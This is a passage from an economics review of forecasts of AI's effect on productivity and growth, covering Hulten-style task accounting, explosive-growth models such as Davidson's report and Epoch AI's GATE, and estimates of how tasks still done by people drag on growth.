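When σ is 0, an economy that has automated half its tasks grows by 2% a year, as the United States has for 150 years. Growth reaches Nordhaus's threshold only when people do 5% of tasks, five years before the last of those tasks is automated. In such an economy, normal productivity growth in 2026 would not be evidence against a growth explosion.

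Yet even in this unfavourable case, growth reaches 5% a year two decades before automation is complete, far enough above the American trend for statisticians to notice. Nordhaus expected such a long approach to the singularity, and wrote that labour's loss of income would "flash warning signals" and leave people time to prepare.

How much warning a test gives depends on the pace of automation. If automation advanced by ten percentage points a year instead of one, machines would go from doing 80% of tasks to doing all of them in two years, and official productivity figures would barely register the change before it was over. But companies would first have to build enough machines to do the work, which takes money and electricity. Investment and electricity generation should therefore rise before productivity does, and both have begun to rise. They would also rise if companies were building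 data centres that never replaced much labour, so the increases are a sign of a possible acceleration but can't confirm one.

Capital's share across the electronics supply chain could help show whether machines are taking over the work of making more machines or companies are just buying more chips from factories that still depend on people. The share should rise in the first case, but the second alone shouldn't raise it. In July 2026 it was flat or falling slightly.

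## Ten-year forecasts built from task cost savings

In 2024 economists began to forecast AI's effect on productivity using experiments that measured how much time chatbots save on particular tasks. The best-known forecast is in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in April 2024. In it, Acemoglu (2025), one of the inventors of the race model, predicted that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. In June 2024, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put other numbers into the same formula and got about 0.7 points a year.

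### Hulten's theorem

Suppose washing dishes accounts for 5% of a restaurant's costs, and a new machine does the job for 20% less. Total costs fall by 1%, so the same money pays for about 1% more meals. A theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 extends this reasoning to a whole economy:

TFP gain = GDP share of the affected tasks × average cost saving on them

The theorem's formula does not include the elasticity of substitution (σ), although nearly all the growth models' results depended on it. When a task becomes slightly cheaper, firms shift some spending between tasks, but this saves them almost nothing extra because they had already chosen the lowest-cost mix. The theorem therefore holds only for small changes, and it assumes competitive markets in which prices reflect costs.

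### Acemoglu's inputs

Acemoglu split each half of the formula in two:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those profitable to automate × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

The exposed share, 19.9% of GDP, comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged whether AI could halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) notes that such ratings measure technical feasibility, which can differ greatly from observed productivity gains.

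Maja Svanberg and colleagues supplied the next input. They estimated that firms would find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of the tasks that computer vision could do. The labour cost saving of 27% is the average of two experiments, one with customer service agents (14%) and one with professionals doing writing tasks (40%). Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of exposed tasks, and AI saves nothing on the rest. Multiplying the four gives

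0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

or 0.7% over the whole decade, which is 0.07 points a year. AI affects about 4.6% of GDP in this calculation and makes that part about 15% cheaper. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a response to the first draft, warned readers not to mistake the draft's 0.71% for a yearly figure. Acemoglu later lowered it to 0.66%.

He thought even this estimate was too high. The experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks with a clear measure of success that a system can learn from. Much of the remaining work depends on context and has no such measure, as when a doctor treats a persistent cough. Allowing for these harder tasks lowered the first draft's estimate to below 0.55%.

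The small share of affected tasks limits the forecast more than the small saving on each task does. Even if AI did the same 4.6% of tasks at no labour cost, the formula would give only 2.6% over the decade.

### The same formula with other inputs

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Range in the studies Aghion and Bunel reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
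| Exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 0.07–1.24 points |

The exposed share accounts for the largest part of the tenfold gap, and it is the weakest of the new inputs. The 60% figure comes from an International Monetary Fund study that rated jobs by the abilities they require. That figure is the share of jobs exposed to AI, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar. But an exposed job usually includes some tasks AI can't do, so 60% is probably too high for a formula about tasks.

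Their correction to the profitable share is more convincing. Svanberg's 23% is the share of exposed tasks that were profitable to automate at the computing costs of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper for a decade. If costs fall by 22% a year, which is one estimate of the recent trend, about half of the exposed tasks become profitable within ten years. If they fall by 50% a year, about 80% do.

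Aghion and Bunel's estimate of the labour cost saving included an experiment in which programmers became 56% more productive. Acemoglu had left that experiment out because its task was so narrowly defined.

They also made a forecast without the formula, by assuming that AI would raise productivity as much as earlier technologies had. AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched computers in the United States around 2000. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because each assumes, without showing, that AI is about as important as the earlier technology. In both approaches, growth returns to its old rate once the whole economy has adopted AI.

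### What the formula drops from the growth models

The formula keeps the task model's central idea, that automation raises output by making particular tasks cheaper, but drops the feedback that made growth accelerate. No choice of inputs could make it predict explosive growth. Even if AI could do every task profitably with no labour cost, the formula would give a gain of 57% over ten years, or 5.7 points a year. In the growth models, complete automation makes output proportional to capital, and growth can rise without limit.

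Part of the missing feedback is capital accumulation. Higher TFP leads to more investment in machines, so with a capital share of one third, a TFP gain of 0.66% eventually raises output by about 1%. Acemoglu added this effect separately and estimated a one-time rise in the level of GDP of 0.9% to 1.2% over the decade, or up to about 1.6% if AI set off an investment boom.

These forecasts also leave out automated research. Acemoglu thought AI-driven scientific breakthroughs were unlikely to add much to growth within ten years. Aghion and Bunel expected automated research to raise growth permanently, though they noted that when an AI system suggests millions of new materials, somebody still has to test them in a laboratory. They left research out because it was too hard to quantify, and said their estimate could therefore be a lower bound. But they also warned that a few dominant technology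 companies could discourage new firms and reduce the gains.

Acemoglu was more pessimistic here about new tasks, which had protected workers in the race model. He thought that AI could create valuable ones, for example by giving nurses, teachers or electricians reliable information for harder problems, but he doubted that this would happen unless the industry changed direction. He also pointed out that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, have negative social value but still count towards GDP because companies earn money from them.

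His illustration uses a survey experiment in which many students would have preferred a world without the social media they use. He applied its results to social media, digital advertising and spending on cyber attacks and defences, and calculated that harmful new tasks could add up to 2% to GDP while reducing welfare by the equivalent of 0.72%. The exact figures mean little because the experiment covered only social media. The more important result is that GDP rises while welfare falls, which implies that GDP could overstate how much AI benefits people.

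### When the changes are large

The changes in Acemoglu's forecast are small enough that leaving out σ does not matter. The table below compares the formula with exact results from a task model with a constant σ.

| Change | Formula | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% of GDP becomes 15.4% cheaper | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.74% | 0.77% | 0.84% |
| 50% of GDP becomes 90% cheaper | 45% | 82% | 131% | 216% | 450% |

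In the second row, the formula underestimates the gain in every case, and the true gain depends heavily on σ. The formula's estimate also depends on how the forecaster expresses the saving. When a task becomes 90% cheaper, its productivity rises by 900%, to ten times its former level. Multiplying 900% by the task's share of GDP, one half, gives a gain of 450%, which is correct only if σ is 2. Some forecasters use logarithms instead, which gives the correct answer if σ is 1. For small changes, all these methods give about the same answer.

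This matters for Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, which updates Acemoglu's forecast. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, some without AI and others with one of thirteen models. AI raised base earnings per minute by 81%, three times the 27% in the older studies, and each further year of progress in the models cut the time per task by 8%. Merali extended that trend by five years to get an average productivity gain of 175% for the coming decade. He kept the exposed share and labour's share, and assumed that AI would be cheap enough to use on every exposed task:

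0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 = 0.20

Merali's result is 20% over ten years, almost thirty times Acemoglu's. But a worker who is 175% more productive costs only 64% less per task. With the same inputs, the result is about 10% if σ between the exposed labour and everything else is 0.5, and about 12% if σ is 1. Roughly half of Merali's 20% therefore comes from applying a formula for small changes to a large change.

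The experiment raises another problem for forecasts of this kind, because results from assisted workers may be a poor guide to what firms would save by handing whole tasks to AI. On analytical tasks, the best models working alone earned average grades above 6 out of 7. People working without AI averaged 3.5, and people using AI averaged about 4.3 however good the model was, so those using the strongest models produced worse work than the models did alone. Merali's participants had only a chatbot with limited access to tools, and the gains on tasks that required several steps with other software were too small to distinguish from zero.

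In Jones and Tonetti's account of past automation, a cost saving measured at one moment misses most of the gain. Firms switch to a machine when it costs about as much as a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. Most of the gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than workers do.

### Which tasks count as exposed

A fixed list of exposed tasks also leaves out work that AI becomes able to do later. Each newly feasible task adds to the total, but the formula doesn't predict how many there will be. Calculations by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, show how much this can matter.

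Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, published in November 2025, used 100,000 conversations with Claude in place of expert ratings. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and put the average time saving at about 80%. Anthropic weighted the gains by working time and wages, and assumed the whole economy adopts AI within ten years. This gave an extra 1.8 points of labour productivity growth a year, or 1.1 points of TFP growth. The calculation holds AI's abilities constant, but it also ignores the time people spend checking and correcting the output outside the chat. In a test on 1,000 software tasks, Claude's time estimates were only slightly less accurate than the developers'.

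Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise in January with a million conversations and tested two objections:

| Extra labour productivity growth per year | Chat conversations | Business use through the programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Allowing for tasks at which Claude fails | 1.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Allowing for failures, with σ = 0.5 between the tasks in a job | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

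Weak links within jobs therefore remove much of the gain, even though the economy as a whole is far from automated. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster still spends the same hours in the classroom.

The larger sample contained many more rare tasks, and Anthropic chose its cut-off for excluding them to reproduce the earlier result, so the sample did not independently confirm the 1.8 points. Counting every task that appears in at least 15 of the million conversations raises the estimate to about 5 points a year. That is probably too high, because a handful of conversations does not show that AI speeds up a task everywhere. But the choice of which tasks to count changes the estimate more than either objection Anthropic tested.

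### The forecasts since 2024

Neither Acemoglu nor Aghion and Bunel seem to have changed the two inputs to their forecasts. A later newspaper article by Aghion and Bunel, *What AI means for growth and jobs*, repeats their 2024 estimates. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, updated in November 2026, still attributes the gap between the two forecasts to their original inputs. Acemoglu remains critical of the wider debate, which he called "brainless" in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*.

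Other economists have changed both the inputs and the method. *Miracle or Myth?*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses likely adoption rates, models how gains in one industry affect others, and estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates 0.3 to 0.7 points for the United States and gains up to 50% smaller in the other G7 economies.

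Haskel and Corrado call this approach "task accounting" and cite forecasts of labour productivity gains from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year. Their alternative starts from investment in software, research and other intangible assets. According to the abstract of Haskel's MS2Discovery talk, *AI as an innovation*, this method gives gains of up to 1 point a year for the United States and about 0.3 for Europe.

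By September 2026, some economists had stopped treating the exposed share as fixed. In Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work each year. The mildest of their three scenarios adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. Even sceptics of explosive growth now expect far more growth than Acemoglu did. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, answer "probably not", but consider 4–5% a year, roughly double the recent American rate, a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

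It is too early to tell from productivity statistics which of the two 2024 forecasts is closer. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on total productivity growth was still small, and attributed the recent pickup mainly to causes older than generative AI. This fits Acemoglu's 0.07 points, but most firms were still using AI lightly or not at all, so a much larger gain could still follow.

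## Forecasts of explosive growth built on the same models

Acemoglu's formula cannot produce explosive growth, whatever its inputs. Other forecasters, many of them at research organisations outside universities, kept the feedback loops it omits and asked how likely these were to take effect.

### Two starting points from 2020

In 2020 David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, fitted a single equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the second tenfold rise came far sooner than the first. In Roodman's equation the growth rate rises with a power of output, and the fitted curve reaches infinity by 2047. With random shocks included, the median date for growth to pass 30% a year is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065, according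 to Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*

The model's weakness is that it puts world growth in 2019 at about 7%, twice the actual rate, and its forecast dates depend on that starting point. If growth doubles each time output quadruples, output becomes infinite after 1/(0.5 × g) years, where g is the starting growth rate. That is 29 years from 2019 at 7% growth, close to Roodman's date, but 57 years at 3.5%. Davidson's version, which starts from actual recent growth, predicts explosive growth about 40 years later.

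Trammell and Korinek's survey, first published the same year, is theoretical and contains no forecast. It works out what AI would do to growth and wages under different assumptions. The 2025 revision finds that automating production robustly raises growth, while automating research alone may not. These results depend on machines being able to do certain work, so someone who wants a probability also has to judge whether and when machines will do it, and how far to trust the model.

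### Davidson's 30%

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had estimated about an 80% chance that AI would push world growth to 20–30% a year by 2100. To test this forecast against economics, her colleague Davidson asked how likely growth above 30% a year was by 2100, and whether growth theory gave good reason to dismiss that possibility.

The theory Davidson favoured explains both the long acceleration in growth and its end. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. Labour was then "accumulable", Davidson's term for an input that grows when output grows. From about 1880, richer families in the leading economies had fewer children, which broke this feedback loop. Growth since then has been steady, as Jones's idea production function implies when the number of researchers grows steadily. If AI systems could replace workers, extra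 output would again buy extra labour, and the loop would restart.

Economists who had forecast growth to 2100 did not expect it to be explosive. In the survey Davidson found, their average estimate for growth per person was 2.1% a year, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. But they had been shown growth rates only for 1900–2000, and the survey did not mention AI.

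Davidson's own probability is mostly a product of three judgements:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2080, AI can do any job that a person can do remotely | 45% |
| Such AI tends to cause explosive growth | 80% |
| No unforeseen bottleneck prevents it | 75% |
| All three | 27% |

A small allowance for explosive growth from other causes brings the total to about 30%. The first figure is a weighted average of three forecasts of AI progress and does not draw on growth economics. Cotra's framework, which estimates when enough computing power will be affordable, gets 70% of the weight. The second figure uses the growth models. Davidson put 80% on theories in which ideas drive growth, raised this to 90% because some other theories also predict explosive growth, and cut it back to 80% because the models might fail in an economy unlike any they had been tested on. He had done very little research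 on the third figure.

He warned that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%, and in the main text he commits only to "more than 10%". The breakdown is more useful than the total because readers can replace his estimates with their own. For example, someone who was certain in 2026 that such AI would arrive by 2080 would get 60% from the same reasoning.

Nordhaus's tests made Davidson more doubtful of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed his view of the period from 2050 to 2100. He thought the first signs would appear in the market for machine learning, which was growing fast but was too small to affect national statistics. Given how much warning the task model implies, this is a fair response to the tests if automation comes quickly but a weaker one if it comes slowly.

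Davidson took from the papers of 2015–2020 the result that full automation differs in kind from partial automation. To the chapter's point that automating research alone need not raise growth for long when φ is below 0, he replied that finding ways to automate tasks is itself research. Fully automated research would therefore probably lead to automated production, and then no value of φ would prevent explosive growth.

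Davidson's estimate barely accounts for new tasks. He acknowledged that Aghion and colleagues' model handles them badly, because adding a task to it can only lower output. He also discussed a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto in which market competition holds growth steady because new firms keep entering and spread research more thinly. Davidson gave this model little weight, partly because it implies that banning new firms would make output infinite at a finite date.

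### Benjamin Jones's objections

Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2018 chapter with Aghion and Charles Jones, reviewed Davidson's report and thought 30% growth "very unlikely". He objected partly to Davidson's argument that growth had once risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and so might do it again. Benjamin Jones replied that the ratio depends on a very uncertain figure for the distant past. If early growth was 0.03%, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, infinite. The rise of about three percentage points is well established, but nothing in history resembles a rise of nearly thirty.

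Davidson conceded part of this but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to rule out growth of 3%. His reply shows that a jump to 30% can't be dismissed out of hand, but it gives no reason to expect one.

Benjamin Jones also asked what 30% growth would involve. Income would double about every two and a half years and rise several hundredfold in 25 years. Growth on that scale needs new kinds of equipment that make the old worthless. Airlines and pilots, for example, would resist whatever replaced the aeroplane, and governments already struggle with the job losses from ordinary growth. Davidson accepted that resistance could cause long delays, but expected that if one region allowed full automation, others would copy it or end up with far smaller economies than it had.

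The heart of the review is weak links. In 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, and because corn is now so cheap, such feats barely affect GDP. Benjamin Jones doubted that automating the remaining tasks would be enough, because more machines do not always mean more of what people want. A city can have ten times as many self-driving cars without anyone arriving sooner. Faster travel needs an invention, and inventions need experiments. If an AI system asked for a larger particle collider to test its theory, physicists would wait years for the result. (He also saw no sign in 2021 that machine learning was close to taking over general cognitive work, a point that has aged much less well.)

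Davidson answered that output could rise a long way before any such limit mattered. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while world output is about $10,000 per person, so bringing everyone up to their level would increase output a hundredfold without requiring new kinds of product. Benjamin Jones replied that poor countries stay poor largely because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and that nobody had explained how AI would solve these problems. Another problem with the example is that rich people spend heavily on land in desirable places and on other people's time, and AI can't supply everyone with more of either.

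The exchange produced one disagreement that arithmetic can settle. Benjamin Jones said that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%. Davidson said it would quadruple. If machines take over a share β of tasks and do them without limit, output is multiplied by

(1 − β)^(1/ρ) if workers stay in their old tasks

(1 − β)^((1−ρ)/ρ) if displaced workers move to the tasks that are left

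With Davidson's σ of 2/3 (ρ = −0.5) and β at one half, output rises fourfold if displaced workers never find other work and eightfold if they do. Benjamin Jones's figure of a 50% gain looks too low, because it requires both a σ of about 0.37 and displaced workers who stay idle. If they move to other work, output at least doubles even when σ is zero. But a fourfold gain amounts to 30% growth for only about five years, and only if AI automates half the economy in that time.

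Benjamin Jones and Davidson ended up closer than their opening positions suggest. Jones found a decade of 30% growth "more plausible" than a sustained run, and Davidson agreed that a run became less likely the longer it was.

### Twelve arguments from Erdil and Besiroglu

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, examine three arguments for explosive growth and nine against.

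The first argument for explosive growth is another form of the explosion condition from the 2018 chapter. Suppose machines do all the research and φ is −2.1, as Bloom and colleagues estimate. Growth then explodes if the inputs that can be made from output have a weight of more than 68% in production. If AI can replace workers, these inputs include nearly everything except land and other natural resources, so the condition looks easy to meet.

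The second argument does without new ideas altogether. Technology stays constant, and the economy invests in ordinary capital and in digital workers, each of which costs c dollars. Long-run growth is then proportional to

s·c^(−0.7)

where s is the saving rate and 0.7 is labour's weight in production. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c at about $15,000, from the price of computing in 2023 and a middle estimate of the brain's computing power. Growth then passes 30% if people save about 20% of output, which is a normal rate.

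That result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, c is $150,000 and growth with the same saving is only about 6%. The calculation also leaves out robots. If every digital worker needed a $100,000 machine, roughly the price of an industrial welding robot, growth would be about 7%. However, the price of computing had been halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, c would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

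Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument assumes that people continue to do some tasks. With σ at 0.5 and people doing 10% of tasks, unlimited machine work in the other 90% raises output a hundredfold, the same ceiling as in the model of Aghion and colleagues. If that rise took just under 18 years, growth would average 30% a year. They trust this argument least, because machine work will not be unlimited in practice and nobody knows what share of tasks people will still do.

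They then judge how likely each of the nine objections is to prevent explosive growth:

| Objection | Reply | Chance of preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains are too large for restrictions to last everywhere | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Output could still rise about a hundredfold | Unlikely |
| Automation is slow | The last tasks bring the biggest gains, so growth still surges late | Unlikely |
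| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | People would have to keep about a quarter of tasks, with σ near 1/3 | Unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | Past errors in GDP were small and went both ways | Unlikely |
| Ideas are too hard to find | More digital workers are enough | Very unlikely |
| Customers prefer people | Output rises eightfold even with a quarter of tasks reserved and σ at 1/3 | Very unlikely |
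| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets limits | The limits are too far away to matter this century | Very unlikely |

The reply to the objection about regulation relies on the Industrial Revolution, when England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, workers and blueprints for decades, until the government gave up in the 1840s. But the ban slowed only the spread of technology to rivals, and England was using the machines itself. The example is therefore weaker evidence about a country that restricts AI at home because its own voters want it to.

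One of the objections they take most seriously is that automation could be slow. If output rose ten-thousandfold at a steady rate over 80 years, it would grow by only 12% a year. But they think 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible transition, even if the hardest tasks need ten billion times as much computing as the first ones.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all tasks, and they call probabilities below 20% unreasonably low. Suppose "unlikely" means a one in five chance that an objection holds, and "very unlikely" means one in twenty. If the nine objections were independent, the chance that all of them fail would be only 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu reach a higher figure because they expect the objections to succeed or fail together. For example, if AI is very good at solving problems, it will help people get round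 several bottlenecks at once. That is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend on a single guess about how useful a great deal of intelligence is.

"Explosive Growth from AI Automation" (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives even odds of explosive growth if AI can broadly replace human labor. This estimate should be compared with Davidson's 60%, which also assumes that such AI exists. The paper describes Davidson's 30% as conditional in the same way, but that figure already includes the chance that such AI never arrives. The paper takes most of its method from the older growth models and leaves out both the creation of new tasks and the profits that companies need before they will invest in research.

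### GATE

Aghion and colleagues choose a path for the share of tasks that is automated. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model that anyone can run online, instead makes that share depend on computing power.

The link works through "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm needs half as many operations for the same result, effective compute doubles. Automation begins in earnest at one level of effective compute in training and is complete at a higher one. Between the two, each tenfold increase automates the same number of tasks. If those levels are 10^28 and 10^36 operations, each tenfold increase automates an eighth of the tasks that people still did at the start. Users can change both levels, which is necessary because neither is known.

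Computing power also determines how much work machines do on the tasks they can automate. *GATE* divides the computing power available for a task by the amount one digital worker needs, and adds the resulting digital workers to the human ones. The extra output pays for more chips and for hardware and software research, which make it possible to automate more tasks. Epoch AI calls this an automation feedback loop.

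Tasks in the model are complements. The default ρ is −0.65, which gives

σ = 1/(1 − ρ) = 1/1.65 = 0.61

so weak links are built in. They still fail to prevent explosive growth. The table shows how far output can rise if digital workers are unlimited, displaced people move to the remaining tasks and no tasks were automated at the start. Ordinary capital has its default weight of 35%.

| Automated share | Highest output, with ordinary capital fixed | Highest output, if ordinary capital grows with output |
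|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 45 times | 350 times |
| 99% | 2,000 times | 120,000 times |
| 100% | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Tasks that haven't been automated are weak links that limit output, but in this model enough computing power automates them all. Once every task is automated, output is proportional to capital, as in the AK model, and growth is limited by saving, the cost of building quickly and the physical limits of hardware. A lower σ makes the early gains from automation smaller and the later ones larger, but doesn't change this long-run result.

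The forecast therefore depends on the assumption that a finite amount of computing can automate every task, which Restrepo also assumes in his model of work after AGI. The value of σ is less certain than its two decimal places imply, because Epoch AI took it from estimates (0.45 to 0.87) of how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy and applied it to how easily one task replaces another, which is a different quantity.

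With its default settings, the model forecast 23% world growth in 2027, a figure that the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* picked out. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world output. The five large companies that Wachter and Wachter track spent $381 billion on all their capital projects that year.

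Epoch AI took the gap as a sign that the world could be investing far too little. It reasoned that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and that full automation would let AI capture much of that. But in the model, an imaginary planner chooses investment to make people as well off as possible over time and, in the basic version, knows exactly how much computing full automation takes. Real investors do not know this and must also worry about competitors. In a version with uncertainty, the planner can learn from experience, which can delay investment. Epoch AI also concedes in *Announcing GATE* that the model lets software replace people in every task, although much physical work would also need robots, and that this leads to some unrealistic predictions.

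GATE also omits some sources of growth. Research in the model improves only chips and AI software, so there is no automated discovery of drugs or materials. Epoch AI made this choice partly because including general research would often make growth explode in finite time, which the planner's calculation cannot easily handle. The list of tasks is fixed, so people never gain new work, although Epoch AI acknowledges that some economists expect new tasks to prevent full automation. The model also has no competing firms, and therefore no creative destruction. Some of these omissions would raise growth and others would lower it, and GATE's dates are best read as showing how quickly change could happen if the model's assumptions held and investors knew they did.

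### Wages before and after the last task

In 2024, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh used a similar link between computing and automation to study wages. In their model, more computing power lets machines do more complex tasks. Wages depend on whether automation takes tasks away from workers faster than the accumulation of capital makes their remaining tasks more valuable.

The earlier example economy, with σ at 0.5 and one worker, shows both sides of the race:

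| Tasks machines can do | Wage with 18 units of capital | Wage with 72 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 3/4 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 22.1 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With 18 units of capital, the wage rises at first but starts to fall well before machines can do every task. With four times as much capital, it rises for longer but still peaks when machines can do about 88% of tasks. Once machines can do every task, extra capital no longer raises the wage, because a worker earns only what a machine would earn for the same work. So a long rise in wages is not evidence that they will stay high until machines can do every task.

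The wage collapse depends on there being a most complex task. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and enough of the harder ones matter, computing power never automates them all and wages can rise forever. These harder tasks play the same role as new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, except that they exist from the start. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, inventors create new tasks when cheap labour makes it profitable. Korinek and Suh's model has no such mechanism to counteract a fall in wages.

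### Feedback between software, hardware and output

The estimate of φ for the American economy, about −2, covers research as a whole. In 2021 Davidson pointed out that φ is higher in the fields that produce AI, at about 0.8 for computer chips and 0.85 for machine learning software. If progress in those two fields multiplies the number of digital workers, it could speed up research everywhere else, however hard ideas are to find there. In 2025 Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek built a growth model of this process, in which software, hardware and output each contribute to growth in the others.

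The numbers behind *GATE* can illustrate the mechanism. They imply that a lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually makes AI software about 1.25% more efficient and hardware about 5.2% more efficient. Both gains increase the amount of AI labour. If machines do a share b of research tasks and σ is 1, then 1% more AI labour raises research effort by b%, which in turn raises AI labour by b × (1.25 + 5.2)%. Growth explodes if this is more than the original 1%:

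b × 6.45 > 1, or b > 15.5%

Feedback through output lowers the threshold further. If 1% more AI labour raises output by 0.1%, and spending on chips rises in proportion, the feedback from research has to supply only the other 0.9%, so b needs to be only 14%. These figures are close to the 13% in the World Commerce Review column. For comparison, with φ at −2 and a single stock of ideas, machines had to do more than 75% of tasks in both research and production.

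If machines do all software research and nobody improves the chips, the estimated feedback is 1.25, just above the threshold of 1. This estimate relies on data from a chess program. If the true value were 0.9, software progress would fade unless hardware or output also contributed. Hardware has stronger feedback but is slower, because a better chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chips, whereas better software improves computers that are already running.

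The thresholds are sensitive to how much research effort extra spending buys. GATE assumes that effort rises much less than proportionally with spending, which cuts both returns to about a third and raises the threshold for b without the output effect from 15.5% to 44%.

These forecasts are even more sensitive to σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They adopt the basic condition from Aghion and colleagues that each round of feedback must be larger than the last, but use a separate stock of ideas for each field instead of a single one. Automating a small share of research tasks can meet this condition only if σ is 1. With GATE's σ of about 0.6, digital researchers can raise research effort at most about sixfold while people still do half of the research tasks, and about 350-fold while people do a tenth. Those gains could support many years of very fast progress in AI, but the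 feedback can continue without limit only when machines do all the research.

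## Estimating the drag from tasks still done by people

How soon growth could take off depends on how quickly the remaining human tasks are automated and how much they hold back everything else in the meantime. Aghion and colleagues assumed values for both, and users of GATE have to choose their own. Jones and Tonetti estimate the pace of automation in the United States since 1950. They assume a value of σ for the strength of the drag, guided by other economists' estimates, and use both numbers to simulate the future. Their numbers are still preliminary, and most of those below come from the March 2026 version, which differs noticeably from the one circulated in January.

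### What the productivity statistics imply

Tasks are complements, as in the 2017 model, but within each task people and machines are perfect substitutes, and both can get better at it over time. Suppose a task costs $30 if a worker does it and $40 if a machine does. If machines improve by 10% a year and wages stay the same, the machine's cost falls to $30 after three years and the firm switches. The firm saves nothing at first, but ten years after the switch the task costs about $12.

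TFP growth then has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × gap

The baseline is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus any general improvement in the economy. The gap is how much faster machines get better at their tasks than people do at theirs. Official statistics include TFP growth (1.2% a year in American private business from 1950 to 2023) and capital's share (35% on average), but not the baseline or the gap.

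To separate them, Jones and Tonetti start from the effectiveness of workers, which must have grown by 2.3% a year to explain both output and labour's share of income. Part of that growth came from automation, because it concentrates workers on fewer tasks. When machines take over 1% of the tasks people still do, workers become 1/(1 − σ)% more effective, or 1.43% with σ at 0.3. The estimated pace of automation is 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year. Automation therefore explains 1.7 × 1.43 = 2.4 points of growth in workers' effectiveness, slightly more than all of it. That leaves a baseline of about −0.1% a year and a gap of

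(1.2 + 0.1)/0.35 = 3.7

points a year, or 3.6 with unrounded figures.

The calculation assumes that each newly automated task used an average amount of labour. Jones and Tonetti think firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs. If so, each switch frees more workers, automation explains more of the past, and the true gap is larger, so they treat 3.6 points as a minimum. They support this view with the roboticist Hans Moravec's paradox that what is hard for people tends to be easy for machines, and the reverse. People need hours for a long calculation that a computer does instantly, yet they walk across a cluttered room without thinking. The paradox makes their view plausible, but nobody has checked it against data on which tasks firms automated.

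A baseline near zero seems reasonable because the statistics already account for longer schooling. Without a computer, a graduate today is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate was in 1950.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Suppose machines had kept improving at their historical rate, but firms could use them only for the tasks machines already did in 1950. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. The rapid improvement would then have affected an ever smaller part of the economy, and by this estimate private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth.

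| Sector | Remaining tasks automated each year | Gap between machines and people (at least) | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped (at least) |
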